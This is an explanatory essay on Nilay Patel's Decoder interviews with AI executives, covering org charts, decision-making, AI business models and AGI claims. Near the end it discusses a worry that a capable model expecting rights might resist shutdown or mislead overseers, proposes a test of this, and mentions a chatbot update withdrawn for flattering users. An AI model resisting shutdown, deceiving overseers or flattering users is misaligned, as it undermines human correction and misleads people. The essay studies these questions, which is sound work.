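# Nilay Patel's Decoder interviews with AI executives: his recurring questions and what they draw out

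## What does Nilay Patel ask every guest on Decoder, and why?

Decoder is an interview podcast from the technology news site The Verge. Nilay Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, hosts it and mostly interviews chief executives, along with some politicians, academics and fellow reporters. Since 2023, a number of those executives have run AI companies or the AI arm of a larger company. Patel asks them the same two questions he asks executives at carmakers and dating apps: how is your company structured, and how do you make decisions? He and his listeners call these the Decoder questions.

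In the notes to a November episode (The Verge, 2026), Patel recalls that the lawsuits over Napster, the music-sharing service, made him want to practise copyright law while he was still in college. He earned his law degree in 2006, moved into blogging at the gadget site Engadget, left with several colleagues in 2011 to found The Verge, and has edited it since 2014. Decoder began in the autumn of 2020, with a trailer on 27 October. Its senior producers, Cox and Statt, count nearly 100 episodes for 2025 in *All chaos and panic* (2025), a mailbag episode in which they put listeners' questions and complaints to Patel. Other people sometimes host, so not every question asked on Decoder is his.

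It is less clear who owns the show. Vox Media, The Verge's parent from the start, broke itself up in 2026. According to Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands* (2026), James Murdoch's investment firm Lupa Systems agreed in May to buy New York Magazine, the news site Vox and the Vox Media Podcast Network, but not The Verge. Lupa completed the purchase in July. Penske Media, the publisher of Variety and Rolling Stone, acquired The Verge in June, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*. It put The Verge into a new subsidiary called PMX, in which Vox Media's old shareholders keep a minority stake. At the end of November 2026, Decoder's credits still called it a production of The Verge and part of the Vox Media Podcast Network, so Penske owns the newsroom that makes the show and Murdoch's firm owns the network that carries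 it. Neither buyer's announcement mentions Decoder by name, but Penske is more likely to own it because it owns The Verge.

Patel's reason for asking every guest the same questions has to do with the drudgery of podcasting. In the December 2025 mailbag, he called the weekly show "a forever project" and said that much of the producers' effort goes into getting guests to turn up on time with working headphones. To justify that effort, he wanted a structure that would let him learn something over the years and a promise to listeners that he could keep every week. He figured that any chief executive could say how the company was organised and how he or she made decisions, and that nobody could call those questions a trap.

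Asking every guest the same two questions resembles a research method, though Patel doesn't present it as one. It lets him compare a carmaker's answer with an AI lab's, which would be harder if he asked each executive about that week's news. The comparison is rough, because guests choose their own words and their answers go out of date, as happened with The Verge itself. When the writer and YouTube creator Hank Green guest-hosted the show and asked Patel both questions, he marvelled in his introduction in The Verge (2024) that the website made money without a paywall. The site had a paywall by that December and a new owner eighteen months later.

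### One company, two charts

An org chart shows who reports to whom, and most are variations on two designs. A functional organisation groups people by type of work, so a single engineering department serves all the products, as do single design and sales departments. A divisional organisation groups people by product or market, and each division runs most of its own engineering, design and sales.

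A hypothetical AI company has 60 engineers and two products, a chatbot for the public and a coding assistant for businesses. Each product needs a safety filter, and a filter keeps ten engineers busy.

If the company is organized by function, the head of engineering manages all 60 people. Ten of them build one filter for both products, which leaves 50 for everything else. Nobody below the chief executive is responsible for either product as a whole. So if the chatbot and the coding assistant each need 30 of those 50 people, the head of engineering has to leave at least one product short or take the dispute to the chief executive. The sales department may also have promised a bank a feature that engineering never scheduled.

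In a divisional structure, each product has its own chief and 30 engineers. Each chief builds a filter, so 20 people now do what ten did before, and only 40 remain for other work. But each chief can move 20 engineers around without asking anyone. People still quarrel, but now it's because both divisions want the same chips to train their models and neither wants to pay for research that mostly helps the other. The two filters also become less alike, until the coding assistant will answer a dangerous request that the chatbot blocks.

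Real companies mix the designs, as Microsoft did in 2024 when it gathered its consumer AI products into a division called Microsoft AI.

Business historians have long read companies this way. In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), Alfred Chandler traced how four large American firms adopted divisions. One was DuPont, an explosives maker with one department for manufacturing and one for sales. Around the First World War it branched out into paints, dyes and other chemicals. A sales force used to supplying explosives by the ton was bad at selling paint by the can, and the losses led DuPont to reorganise into product divisions in 1921. Someone with the old organisation chart and a list of the new products could probably have guessed at the trouble, but it would have been much harder without the list, because the old structure had worked well enough until the products changed.

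### How guests answer

Patel said in the mailbag that this harmless-sounding question "turns out to be a gotcha question". Some guests arrive unprepared and cannot say how they make decisions. Others avoid describing their company's structure because that, in his words, is "a very political answer". An executive who describes the org chart in public also tells staff which departments matter and which have shrunk, and a candid answer would reveal any coming reorganisation.

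Among guests who do have a framework for decisions, one formula comes up so often that Patel jokes about it. People who have been anywhere near Amazon's headquarters, he says, come out like members of a hive mind, all sorting decisions into the kind they can reverse, and should make fast, and the kind they can't, and should make slowly. Jeff Bezos set out the scheme in his letter to Amazon's shareholders for 2015. (Bezos gave the name Type 1 to the irreversible decisions. Patel has the numbers the other way round, which does the idea no harm.)

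The rule is sensible, but hearing an executive recite it reveals very little about a company, because two executives can both recite it and still disagree about which decisions are reversible. Whether releasing an AI model is reversible, for example, depends on details the rule leaves out. A company can't recall a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, after publishing them for anyone to download, but it can withdraw the same model within an afternoon if it serves it only from its own computers.

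So Patel's next question matters a good deal. He prefers to get the framework first and then compare it with something the company is actually doing. A listener named Joe Rodericks, who has started asking job candidates the decision question, wrote in to request more questions like it that go into greater detail. Patel was tempted. He had admired an episode in which the guest host Jon Fortt interviewed Google's former chief decision scientist, and had wondered about borrowing from it, but he doesn't want to move away from his current approach.

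For example, he asks every car executive he interviews about CarPlay, Apple's software for running a phone's apps on the car's screen. The fight over CarPlay is about who controls the maps and who takes a 30 percent cut of whatever drivers buy through that screen. An executive who has just said that every decision starts with the customer then has to explain why the company's cars lack a feature that customers keep asking for.

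When the producers put the decision question to Patel, he first said that he had no framework and that it was "all chaos and panic every single day". He then took that back and said he aims to be predictable, because the newsroom works in increments of about 20 minutes and an erratic editor would unsettle everyone in it. He makes most decisions quickly, since there will be another story tomorrow. He takes longer to decide what the product should look like or whether to expand to YouTube.

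The last example can be partly checked. Cox and Statt recall in their notes to the mailbag that listeners' two most common questions in 2024 included why Decoder wasn't on YouTube. The channel opened in October 2025, five years after the show began. The decision was slow, but it is harder to tell whether Patel was slow on purpose. The same doubt applies to any executive's account of their own methods.

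Because some guests freeze when asked how they make decisions, Patel suggests that listeners ask their own bosses the same question and start applying for other jobs if the boss can't answer. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from a failure to answer.

An executive who struggles to answer on air may run the company well by habit and never have had to explain how, and one who answers fluently may have been well coached.

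### The 80 percent claim

Patel makes a bolder claim about the structure question, which is that an org chart reveals about 80 percent of a company's problems. The invented AI company and the real DuPont both suggest that an org chart can reveal some problems, but neither supports the 80 percent figure.

To test this properly, someone would have to collect the org charts of, say, fifty companies, hide the names, and have readers write down the problems they expect. Two years later, those lists would be compared with the problems that had surfaced in court filings, staff accounts and the companies' own reports, counting both hits and false alarms. Readers would also have to predict each company's problems from another company's chart, because some predictions, such as "departments fight over resources," are true of almost any company. A reader who names eight problems out of ten has shown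 very little if the wrong chart would have produced seven.

It is also unclear whether the 80 percent refers to the number of problems or their seriousness. An AI company that cannot buy enough chips, or whose training methods have stopped producing better models, may have one problem that outweighs the rest and does not show up in the reporting lines.

The Verge publishes full transcripts of the interviews, which could help test Patel's claim. But when he explained the two questions in December 2025, he gave no tally of right and wrong guesses. He talked about guests who dodged or froze, which is evidence that the question makes executives uncomfortable but doesn't show that their answers predict anything. The 80 percent is best taken as a rule of thumb from someone who has heard many of these answers and, like anyone, probably remembers his correct guesses better than his wrong ones.

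### Ground rules

Decoder gives guests little control over the interview. Patel and his producers do not send questions or agree on topics in advance, and guests cannot approve their answers before release. The show runs ads but does not sell sponsorship that forms part of the conversation. That separation matters because a guest's company may also be an advertiser. The December 2025 mailbag ran ads for Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, MongoDB, Amazon's advertising business, LinkedIn and Twilio, and the chief executive of any of these would be a plausible guest.

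The Decoder questions are an exception to the first rule, because anyone who has heard a few episodes knows they are coming. Guests therefore have time to rehearse a smooth answer, and those who have no answer have ignored ample notice. The rules probably also affect who comes on the show. Plenty of executives accept them, but Patel complained in the mailbag that the heads of enterprise software companies, whom he would love to ask about their products, don't come.

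Patel has now written a book based on the two questions. He had signed the deal by December 2025, and on 24 November 2026 The Verge announced the title, *How to Get What You Want: An Instruction Manual for Ambitious People*, in a short episode where Hank Green, who had read an early draft, interviewed him about it. St. Martin's will publish it on 27 May 2027, and Pan Macmillan will publish the British edition the same day under a business imprint. The announcement promises advice on being more effective in work and life, so the book sounds more like the help Joe Rodericks wanted for his job interviews than a study of how much you can correctly infer from an org chart.

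## What have AI executives said about their org charts, decisions and business models?

Mustafa Suleyman has answered the Decoder questions twice, eighteen months apart, and Microsoft changed his job in between. He co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and later started Inflection. In 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology, hired most of its staff, and made Suleyman chief executive of Microsoft AI.

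### Microsoft AI

In the December 2024 interview *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, Patel asked Suleyman how his unit was structured. Suleyman said it ran Microsoft's consumer products (the search engine Bing, the Edge browser, the news site MSN and the Copilot assistant), with about 10,000 people and its own profit and loss account. Patel said that sounded like a lot of losses. Suleyman replied that the unit was very profitable, then conceded that the AI part hadn't paid off yet. He spent over half his time on the Bing business, which had grown 18 percent in the latest quarter.

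Suleyman also told Patel that his division trained models roughly the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 and left anything larger to OpenAI. Microsoft gave OpenAI money and computing power in return for its models. Suleyman said that each step up in scale takes an enormous amount of hardware, and that only three or four labs would be able to afford the next ones. "We won't duplicate that between us and OpenAI," he said. Patel asked whether he had a backup plan, since OpenAI could reportedly leave the deal by declaring that it had reached AGI. Suleyman said no, but added that Microsoft would be able to train the best models in the world "whatever happens", a phrase Patel noted he kept using.

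By June 2026 Microsoft was doing what Suleyman had said it wouldn't. In Decoder's *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, Patel asked again how Microsoft AI was structured and where it fit in the company. Suleyman answered by describing the new terms Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in October 2025, which let Microsoft keep licensing OpenAI's models and also pursue superintelligence by itself. Since then he had been hiring a Superintelligence team and building clusters of chips large enough to train frontier models, the most capable kind.

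Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported the team's launch that November, with Microsoft AI's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, among those moving over. Meta gave its AI group a similar name in June 2025, and Fortune (2025) called the rebranding "better marketing than science". At Microsoft, though, Suleyman's job changed along with the name. He went from running products to supplying models, which is closer to heading a department in a functional organisation. In 2024 he praised Microsoft's discipline about profit and loss because it made people think about what customers would pay for. Patel didn't ask him in 2026 whether he still had his own profit and loss account.

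Suleyman was open about the motive. He expected superintelligence to be the most valuable technology ever made, and he didn't think Microsoft could depend on another firm for it "for all eternity". OpenAI, meanwhile, had started competing with Microsoft by selling ChatGPT to businesses and working on its own data centres and chip. He said OpenAI's models still powered most of what Microsoft did, and he thought his own lab would need another two or three years to become one of the great labs.

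He was much vaguer about when Microsoft had decided this. Asked whether it had been the plan when he was hired, he said it had been the plan "for the last 18 months". Eighteen months before June 2026 is December 2024, the month he told Patel that Microsoft would leave the biggest models to OpenAI. Later in the interview he dated the decision to early 2025. He also said that OpenAI's boardroom crisis of November 2023 had triggered the change, and that the change was under way well before the crisis. The dates are consistent if doubts built up slowly and a formal decision came later. In that case, the structure he described in 2024 was already on its way out. Patel's 80 percent claim suggests that a listener could have used that structure to predict Microsoft's problems, but the words "whatever happens" would have been a better guide.

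Patel tried to find out who had approved the money. He first asked Suleyman what the conversation with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had been like. Suleyman said the decision belonged to Nadella, "Amy, Brad, and many other people". Patel replied that frontier models are expensive, so Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, must have agreed to the budget at some point. He asked whether there had been a meeting or just a text message. Suleyman repeated that the decision dated from early 2025, called the investment significant and moved on to Microsoft's Maia 200 chip, which he said was 30 percent cheaper than Nvidia's GB200.

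Suleyman gave Patel a rough date and some names, but not the budget or an account of how anyone was persuaded. He also didn't say how many people worked on the new team or who had taken over Bing and Copilot. An executive at a listed company can't casually disclose a budget on a podcast, but he could have described the meeting without giving the figure.

He said much more about his working routine. In 2024 his teams worked for six weeks, then met in person for a seventh to review what had happened and plan the next cycle. Each team had to state in one sentence what it would deliver, specifically enough that everyone could tell afterwards whether it had. By 2026 the cycles ran for six to eight weeks, and staff had the dates for the whole year.

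The newer element was the squad, a group drawn from several disciplines to carry out one mission. It is run by a "directly responsible individual", or DRI, who often manages nobody. Suleyman argued that pushing a mission through is exhausting, while managers mostly coach, remove obstacles and help with careers. Separating the jobs lets him replace the DRI every two or three cycles, or roughly three to six months, without changing anyone's boss. One risk is that a squad member's DRI and manager want different things, and Suleyman didn't say whose view would prevail.

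The answer is useful for anyone who runs a team, but it only covers how Microsoft AI carries out a goal after somebody has chosen it. The same six-week cycle would have worked equally well for improving Bing or for training a rival to GPT-5. The framework doesn't explain how Microsoft reached its largest AI decision in those eighteen months, which was to stop relying on OpenAI for frontier models.

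### Google and the web

Google's big reorganisation came earlier, in April 2023, when it combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as a move to keep from falling behind. Three weeks later, in Decoder's *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023), Patel asked Google's chief executive to explain it.

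Pichai's main reason for merging the two groups was that more capable models needed more computing power than either group could get alone, so Google had to pool it. A company organized into divisions would expect them to fight over chips, and Google settled the dispute by merging them. The two groups had started building the Gemini model together before the merger. Google was also moving from research to commercial products, which need a lot of safety testing.

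Patel then asked Pichai how he had chosen between two leaders and two cultures, and whether he had done it by phone, in a meeting or with a note written by Gmail. "We had a lot of good meetings," Pichai said. By his account, both leaders got what they wanted, with Jeff Dean, who had led Google's side, spending more time on engineering as chief scientist and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind running the combined lab. That may be true, but it leaves out reports of a culture clash over AI at Google and of DeepMind's failed attempt to win more independence from the company. The notes to The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, Patel's interview with Hassabis that July, link to those reports.

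The merger also matters to Patel because Google puts the resulting models into Search. When Search answers a question itself, readers have less reason to click through to the website that supplied the information. Fewer visitors means less income for publishers that rely on advertising. Patel uses the term "Google Zero" for the point when Google Search stops sending any visitors to other websites.

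Patel has pressed Pichai for years on whether Google will keep sending traffic to websites. In 2023 he asked whether the new AI answers would send out as much as before. Pichai said showing plenty of links was a design goal and he was optimistic. Patel raised the issue again in May 2025, in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next AI platform shift*, after the News Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, had called Google's new AI Mode "theft". Pichai replied that Google was sending people to a wider range of sites, that visitors were staying longer, and that its count of available web pages had risen by 45 percent in two years. Patel asked, "But if it was increasing, wouldn't they be less angry with you?"

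Both men could be right. Suppose Google sends 1,000 visits, split evenly among ten websites. A year later it sends 1,200, split evenly among 20. Total traffic has risen 20 percent, but each of the original ten sites has lost 40 percent of its visits, falling from 100 to 60. Pichai more or less granted this when he said that "someone may individually see less". Patel asked whether any public data showed that AI answers send out more traffic than the old results page did. Pichai talked about the quality of the visits and pointed to no such data. Publishers can count only their own visitors, so settling the argument would take data from Google.

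By May 2026, Patel was asking the question more bluntly. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, he returned with Pichai to the reorganisation that followed ChatGPT and asked whether publishers are right to plan for no search traffic at all. Pichai reluctantly admitted that at least one Search feature was more opinionated than it should be.

Patel has a stake in this because he edits a website. In his introduction, he disclosed to listeners that The Verge's parent belonged in 2025 to the alliance that accused Google of theft. He also told Pichai that if he were founding The Verge now, he would start with a TikTok channel and perhaps YouTube, and definitely not a website like the one he has.

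Patel extends the argument to companies that sell things, and calls it the DoorDash problem, after the food delivery service. A customer asks an AI agent for a sandwich, and the agent orders it from whichever service suits. The service still has to deliver the sandwich but loses the chance to show adverts, sell a subscription or suggest a dessert, so Patel asks why it would let the agent in. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told him that Uber would try it and, if it proved valuable, charge the agent a large fee. Pichai compared agents to credit cards, which merchants accept despite the fees because they bring in more business. Suleyman had argued in 2024 that the sandwich seller's own AI would still advertise to the customer's AI. Pichai's comparison is better than Suleyman's argument, but it assumes that agents will bring in new orders, and the seller loses money if they only reroute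 existing ones.

### IBM and the bubble

In the 2025 interview, Patel also asked Pichai which AI product could earn back what Google was spending. Pichai mentioned subscriptions and recalled that Gmail began as a side project and later led Google into office software. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, was more willing to work through the numbers.

Williams, in *IBM's Krishna*, reports Krishna's estimate that filling a one-gigawatt data centre with current AI chips costs about $80 billion. By his figures, the industry's announcements imply about 100 gigawatts, or $8 trillion, and companies would need some $800 billion a year in profit just to service that capital. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there's 'no way' hyperscalers*, led with the pessimistic part of Krishna's view. But in the same interview, The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans in the AI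 era*, Krishna said no when Patel asked him outright whether AI was a bubble.

Krishna thinks the companies are in a race for users like the one in social media. If another $50 billion buys a slightly better model that attracts 200 million more people, he considers it worth spending. That is $250 per new user, which a company might recover from paying subscribers but perhaps not from free users. He thinks perhaps ten companies will compete and two or three will win. The losers' assets will sell for 30 cents on the dollar, and whoever buys them at that price can make money. He expects the equity to earn a return and some of the debt to go unpaid. Both can happen only across the industry as a whole, because a failed company's lenders are normally paid before its shareholders.

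Many people would call this a bubble. Krishna compared it to the fibre-optic cable laid around 2000, which lost some investors a lot of money but later carried the modern internet. Patel said that fibre from that period still works, whereas AI chips are already failing at rates of 3 to 9 percent and newer ones soon outclass them. Krishna answered that the buildings, power plants and networking equipment would survive, and that operators run the chips hard on purpose because the speed is worth the failures.

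But his $80 billion is the cost of filling the building, so it doesn't include the concrete and steel. If owners have to replace $8 trillion of equipment every five years, they will spend an average of $1.6 trillion a year on replacements. The $800 billion is profit, so they would have to earn it on top of that.

The falling costs Krishna expects would make this problem worse for anyone buying computing power now. He expects better chips, new chip designs and more efficient software each to cut the cost of AI tenfold, or a thousandfold together. He would be satisfied with the square root of that, about thirtyfold, within five years. That would be wonderful for IBM's customers, but it would also mean that computing power bought for $80 billion today would cost less than $3 billion by then. Krishna can be frank about this because IBM sells to businesses and isn't competing for chatbot users.

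IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that culture and focus mattered more than formal structure. His answer about decisions was better than most because he described a test that could have proved him wrong. IBM has invested heavily in quantum computing, which customers can't yet put to practical use. To find out whether anyone was interested, he had the team release its quantum software for free, and 650,000 people now use it. If only 1,000 people had used it, he said, he would have told his staff, "These are your physics friends. This is not a market."

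### Patel's case about consumers

Krishna treats businesses and consumers as two different markets, and Patel makes the same distinction in his own argument. Patel told Suleyman in June 2026 that AI suits companies because they control their own databases and have plenty of repetitive work and old systems that a model can handle more efficiently. Ordinary people get chatbots, he argued, while the industry wants electricity, land and memory chips that others could use, and trains its models on work that people put online for human readers. Patel thinks no consumer product is yet good enough to make the public accept that trade. He put the complaint more bluntly in the title of an essay, "The people do not yearn for automation".

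Patel's standard for a good enough product is something like Uber, whose usefulness is obvious. In 2025, he told Pichai that with a smartphone you can push a button and "a Toyota Camry will show up", then asked which AI products, other than the general chatbot, would have that sort of impact. Pichai named coding tools, Google's research assistant NotebookLM, a video maker and software that writes up doctors' appointments, most of which are tools for work. Patel had made a similar comparison in his 2024 interview with Suleyman. He said Google fought many copyright lawsuits in its early years and mostly got away with it because search was so obviously useful, and he doubted that AI companies had earned the same leniency.

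As evidence, Patel cites polls, students booing graduation speakers who praised AI, and communities banning data centres. He told Suleyman that young people like AI less the more they use it and that this was clear "in every single poll", but he didn't name one. Even if the pattern is that consistent, it doesn't show that the products are bad. Students and junior staff may use AI heavily because everyone around them does, and resent it for that reason. Opposition to data centres is even weaker evidence, because people may oppose one near their homes even if they like the products it supports.

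Suleyman's best reply was that billions of people a month get "immense value" from chatbots. He gave the examples of a mother helping with homework and a small business owner who needs a cash flow forecast. His total probably counts people more than once if they use several chatbots, but the number is huge either way. The previous autumn, Krishna had said Google's chatbot alone had 650 million users. So many people would be unlikely to keep returning to something they found useless, and Patel didn't argue that they did. He said his claim was "not that there's no value, but the value exchange is not clear enough", and Suleyman answered, "Fair enough."

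The concession was reasonable, because the number of users can't settle that narrower claim. Most people use chatbots for free, so their use shows that a chatbot is worth a few minutes of their time, but not whether it is worth having a data centre nearby. Suleyman addressed data centres separately, saying that Microsoft's new ones recirculate their cooling water and that the company had promised to protect local residents from higher electricity bills. These measures reduce what the public gives up, which may be easier than inventing another product like Uber.

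The business half of Patel's argument is weaker than he makes it sound, and he supplied some of the evidence against it himself. Later in the same interview, he brought up Amazon, which had taken down a leaderboard of AI use because employees were running up their totals to climb it. He also said Uber had used up its AI budget for the year without seeing any value from it. Suleyman blamed such cases on badly set budgets and said people told him every day that AI had transformed their work.

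## How does Patel question claims about AGI, superintelligence and safety?

When an executive says that AI will soon outdo people, Patel tests the claim against specifics, as he does with decision frameworks. He asks what a term like "AGI" or "superintelligence" means and how the guest would measure it. Then he checks the claim against a field he knows, usually law, and against products that people can already use and The Verge has tested. He took most of these steps in his June 2026 interview with Suleyman, but he left the definitions until the end and so missed the chance to ask a good question.

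### Three words for what comes next

A couple of weeks before that interview, Demis Hassabis closed Google's developer conference by saying that we were in "the foothills of the singularity". On Decoder, Patel asked Suleyman whether the singularity was the same thing as superintelligence, which he thought Suleyman was saying had arrived. Suleyman objected that he had only said it was coming, then talked about computing power. Patel got a definition of each term only in the last minutes, when he asked for tight ones.

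Suleyman defines AGI as AI that is "as good as most people at most things". He says a superintelligence far exceeds people at many tasks and also discovers new knowledge by itself, such as new molecules or materials. He places the singularity well after that, when a superintelligence repeatedly improves itself at an ever faster rate. He thought it was decades away and "a little bit too wacky for my taste".

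Because he had those definitions from the start, Patel could have asked about an apparent contradiction. Early on, Suleyman said superintelligence was "just around the corner". Near the end, he said that matching people at most tasks was "still very far from superintelligence", and that the field probably needed a couple more big breakthroughs. He can believe both if he expects the breakthroughs soon, but a listener couldn't tell whether to expect superintelligence in three years or fifteen.

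His distinction between superintelligence and the singularity is also unclear. He said compounding progress would require models that help choose which hypotheses to pursue, generate their own training data and perhaps redesign their own architecture. A model that does some of this is already helping to improve its successor, long before progress goes "off into infinity".

### The argument from computing power

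Suleyman bases these expectations mainly on the past 15 years, in which, he said, developers have increased the computation they put into these models a trillionfold and the same general approach has worked for text, images, audio and code. He called the improvement "log-linear", meaning that each tenfold increase in computing raises a model's score by a roughly equal amount. A model that scores 40 percent on a test and gains ten points per tenfold increase would need 100 times the computing to reach 60 percent and 1,000 times to reach 70.

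The trend has held for a long time, and people who predicted its end have mostly been wrong. Suleyman's forecast also didn't depend on language models being the final design. He expected another thousandfold increase, apparently within three years, to bring AI level with people on many more tasks, as he said had happened with coding in the previous six months. He said it was an open question whether language models could then reach superintelligence.

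His forecast assumes that the growth speeds up. A trillionfold increase over 15 years is about sixfold a year, which would give roughly 250-fold in three years rather than a thousandfold. Some of the past gains also came from better designs. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so "the same general-purpose architecture" over 15 years can only mean neural networks in a broad sense.

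Suleyman also credited more than computing power for his new model, MAI-Thinking-1. Patel asked whether Suleyman's team had simply collected the data and run the training with more chips. Suleyman said no, and described careful filtering of the data and unusually stable training runs. His team had avoided distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. He thought distillation was a quick way to catch up with the stronger model but doubted it would let his lab overtake it.

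The model scored 97 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Suleyman said it roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 "at least on the benchmarks". He added that Microsoft hadn't yet deployed it at scale. Neither a high benchmark score nor a rising trend in scores is enough to show that a model does better work.

### "What are your measures?"

Patel objected that coding is unusually easy to check because a program either runs or fails. A judge doesn't validate a legal brief the way a computer validates code, he said, and a lawyer who gets it badly wrong can go to jail.

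This matters because developers train the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. A computer can score millions of programs cheaply, but scoring millions of legal arguments would take many lawyers, who would often disagree.

Suleyman replied that code is less clear-cut than Patel suggested, because a program can run perfectly and still be hard to extend or maintain, or not be the app the customer wanted. Those are matters of judgment, yet models have improved at them. He also said that conversation has no automatic test, but chatbots had reached "basically human-level performance" by learning from real use.

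The first half of that reply is strong, and law also supports it, because some legal work is easy to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A computer can look up whether a case exists, but it has much more trouble judging whether the case helps the client. Both coding and law include work that a machine can check and work that it can't, so Patel's contrast is about how much of each they involve.

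Suleyman's claim about conversation is weaker. He said that chatbots had achieved it by most people's measures. Patel stopped him to say that he disagreed with almost all of this, and asked, "What are your measures?"

Suleyman gave two examples. The first was his AI assistant, which reads his messages and documents each day and writes a briefing with suggested actions that he said was "better than what my chief of staff can produce". The second was that many millions of people use chatbots every day for emotional support, therapy and advice. Patel pointed out that these are different skills even in people, since he knows some who make excellent lists but are very bad at comforting anyone. Suleyman then offered a broader definition, in which chat succeeds if a back-and-forth satisfies some goal, such as finding a sports score or getting advice about a difficult talk with a manager. He said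 hundreds of millions of people get that every day and might otherwise need an expert, a friend or a paid coach. He acknowledged that one could quibble over whether this was technically human level.

The objection matters. The briefing example at least compares the assistant with a person, but the comparison comes from a single user who sells the product. He could improve it by having both the assistant and the chief of staff summarise the same inbox for a month, then rating the summaries without knowing which was which. The second measure counts users, who may also choose a product because it is convenient, free or flattering. Learning from real use can make a chatbot more pleasing without making it a better counsellor. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT fawn over people, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

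Patel could have pressed this further with evidence from The Verge, whose staff test chatbots and gadgets for a living, but he cited none of their results. He said that he disagreed and had his own measures, but didn't say what they were.

Patel did better when he quoted Suleyman. Four months earlier, Suleyman had told the *Financial Times* that most of the white-collar tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people "will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. Patel read this out and said it meant those people wouldn't have jobs in a year. Suleyman answered that he had said tasks, which economists distinguish from jobs. If software takes over the routine parts of a lawyer's day, the lawyer can spend more time on judgment.

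Suleyman was right about the wording. But the quoted forecast was that *most* tasks would be *fully* automated, which would transform a law firm even if nobody lost a job, and Patel fell back to asking whether Suleyman still expected that on the same timeline. Suleyman said the change might take a few years, a decade or 20 years, and that how people governed the technology mattered more. His original forecast comes due between about February and August 2027, and it will be fairly easy to check, unlike most claims about superintelligence.

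### What Patel thinks

In April 2026 Patel called the idea that AGI is already here "pure nonsense", but he treats the limits of language models as unsettled. In June he told Suleyman that he had "a lot of open questions" about whether these models lead to AGI, because they "don't actually know anything".

Here Patel skipped his own first step, because he never said what he meant by "know". Suleyman replied that a language model stores a highly compressed version of human knowledge, and that it's useful for this storage to be looser than a database. Models are also learning to use ordinary software, so they can look up what they haven't stored. They can still make the mistakes Patel had in mind, but Suleyman's reply means that Patel needed a narrower complaint, such as that a model can't reliably detect its own errors.

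His April verdict has since become harder to defend. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The proofs are new knowledge, which Suleyman had included in his definition of superintelligence. The same month METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

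Patel could answer that computers can check both proofs and programs, so by his argument these fields should progress fastest. That is a fair defence of the distinction he drew in June, but a weaker defence of what he said in April, because METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Suleyman defines AGI as being as good as most people at most things. By that definition, the claim that AGI is here is still false for physical work, but it is now reasonably debatable for work at a computer, so "nonsense" is too strong.

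### Whether Claude is conscious

Towards the end of the June interview, Patel brought up Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. His colleague Field had written in *Does Anthropic think Claude is alive?* that the company describes Claude as "a new kind of entity" that might be conscious. Patel found it funny that Anthropic would reject the word "alive" but not rule out "conscious", and he asked Suleyman for his view.

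Suleyman called Anthropic's approach "really, really dangerous". He objected to Claude's constitution, the document Anthropic uses to train the model's values and behaviour, because it includes speculation about Claude's welfare. He said Anthropic's staff had designed Claude to seem human and then been fooled by it. He thinks suffering defines consciousness and is inherently biological, and he wants AI to be a controllable tool.

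Patel said, "I think I agree with you," and added only that happiness seemed to him a better sign of consciousness than suffering. He didn't ask Suleyman how he would measure consciousness, although he had asked how he would measure chat. The claim about consciousness was the only large one in the interview that Patel barely questioned, and it was probably the hardest to test.

Anthropic's stated position is more cautious than Patel's summary, which was that the company either believes Claude is conscious or doesn't know. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic writes, "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" (a being whose interests count morally), and considers the question live enough to justify caution.

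Three months later, Suleyman (2026) set out the full case against this in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, arguing that Anthropic's reasoning is circular. He says the company trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, Claude repeats the uncertainty, and people take this as a hint of an inner life. He is right that Claude's remarks about itself are poor evidence. But so are the denials of a model trained to deny having feelings, so the point can't show that AI isn't conscious. And the passages he quotes from the constitution don't cite Claude's remarks as the reason for caution.

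Suleyman's biological argument is that consciousness probably evolved to help living things stay alive, and that language models have no body to keep stable. Many serious researchers find this plausible. Suleyman writes that the science "is not settled" and that consciousness "may" arise only in living systems, yet he opens the essay by stating flatly that AIs are not conscious. If the more cautious claim is right, he and Anthropic disagree about how likely AI consciousness is and what to do about a small chance of it.

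The safety argument is that a very capable system that has learned to expect rights might resist people who want to switch it off, whether or not it feels anything. As an example of how far this has already gone, Suleyman cites Anthropic's "retirement interview" with an older model, Claude Opus 3. The model said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a blog. A blog is an easy precaution if the model might have interests, but Suleyman worries about what a more powerful model would learn to ask for.

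Researchers could test part of this by training two copies of a model, one with the passages about welfare and one without, and comparing how often each resists shutdown or misleads its overseers. If the copies behaved alike, Suleyman's strongest objection would be much weaker. If the copy trained with the passages resisted more often, Anthropic would have a good reason to rewrite the document even if it remained unsure about consciousness.

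Suleyman has a commercial interest here, since Microsoft buys Anthropic's models and is building rivals to them. He also praised Anthropic in June, saying its people were open-minded and trying to do the right thing.

### Slowing down

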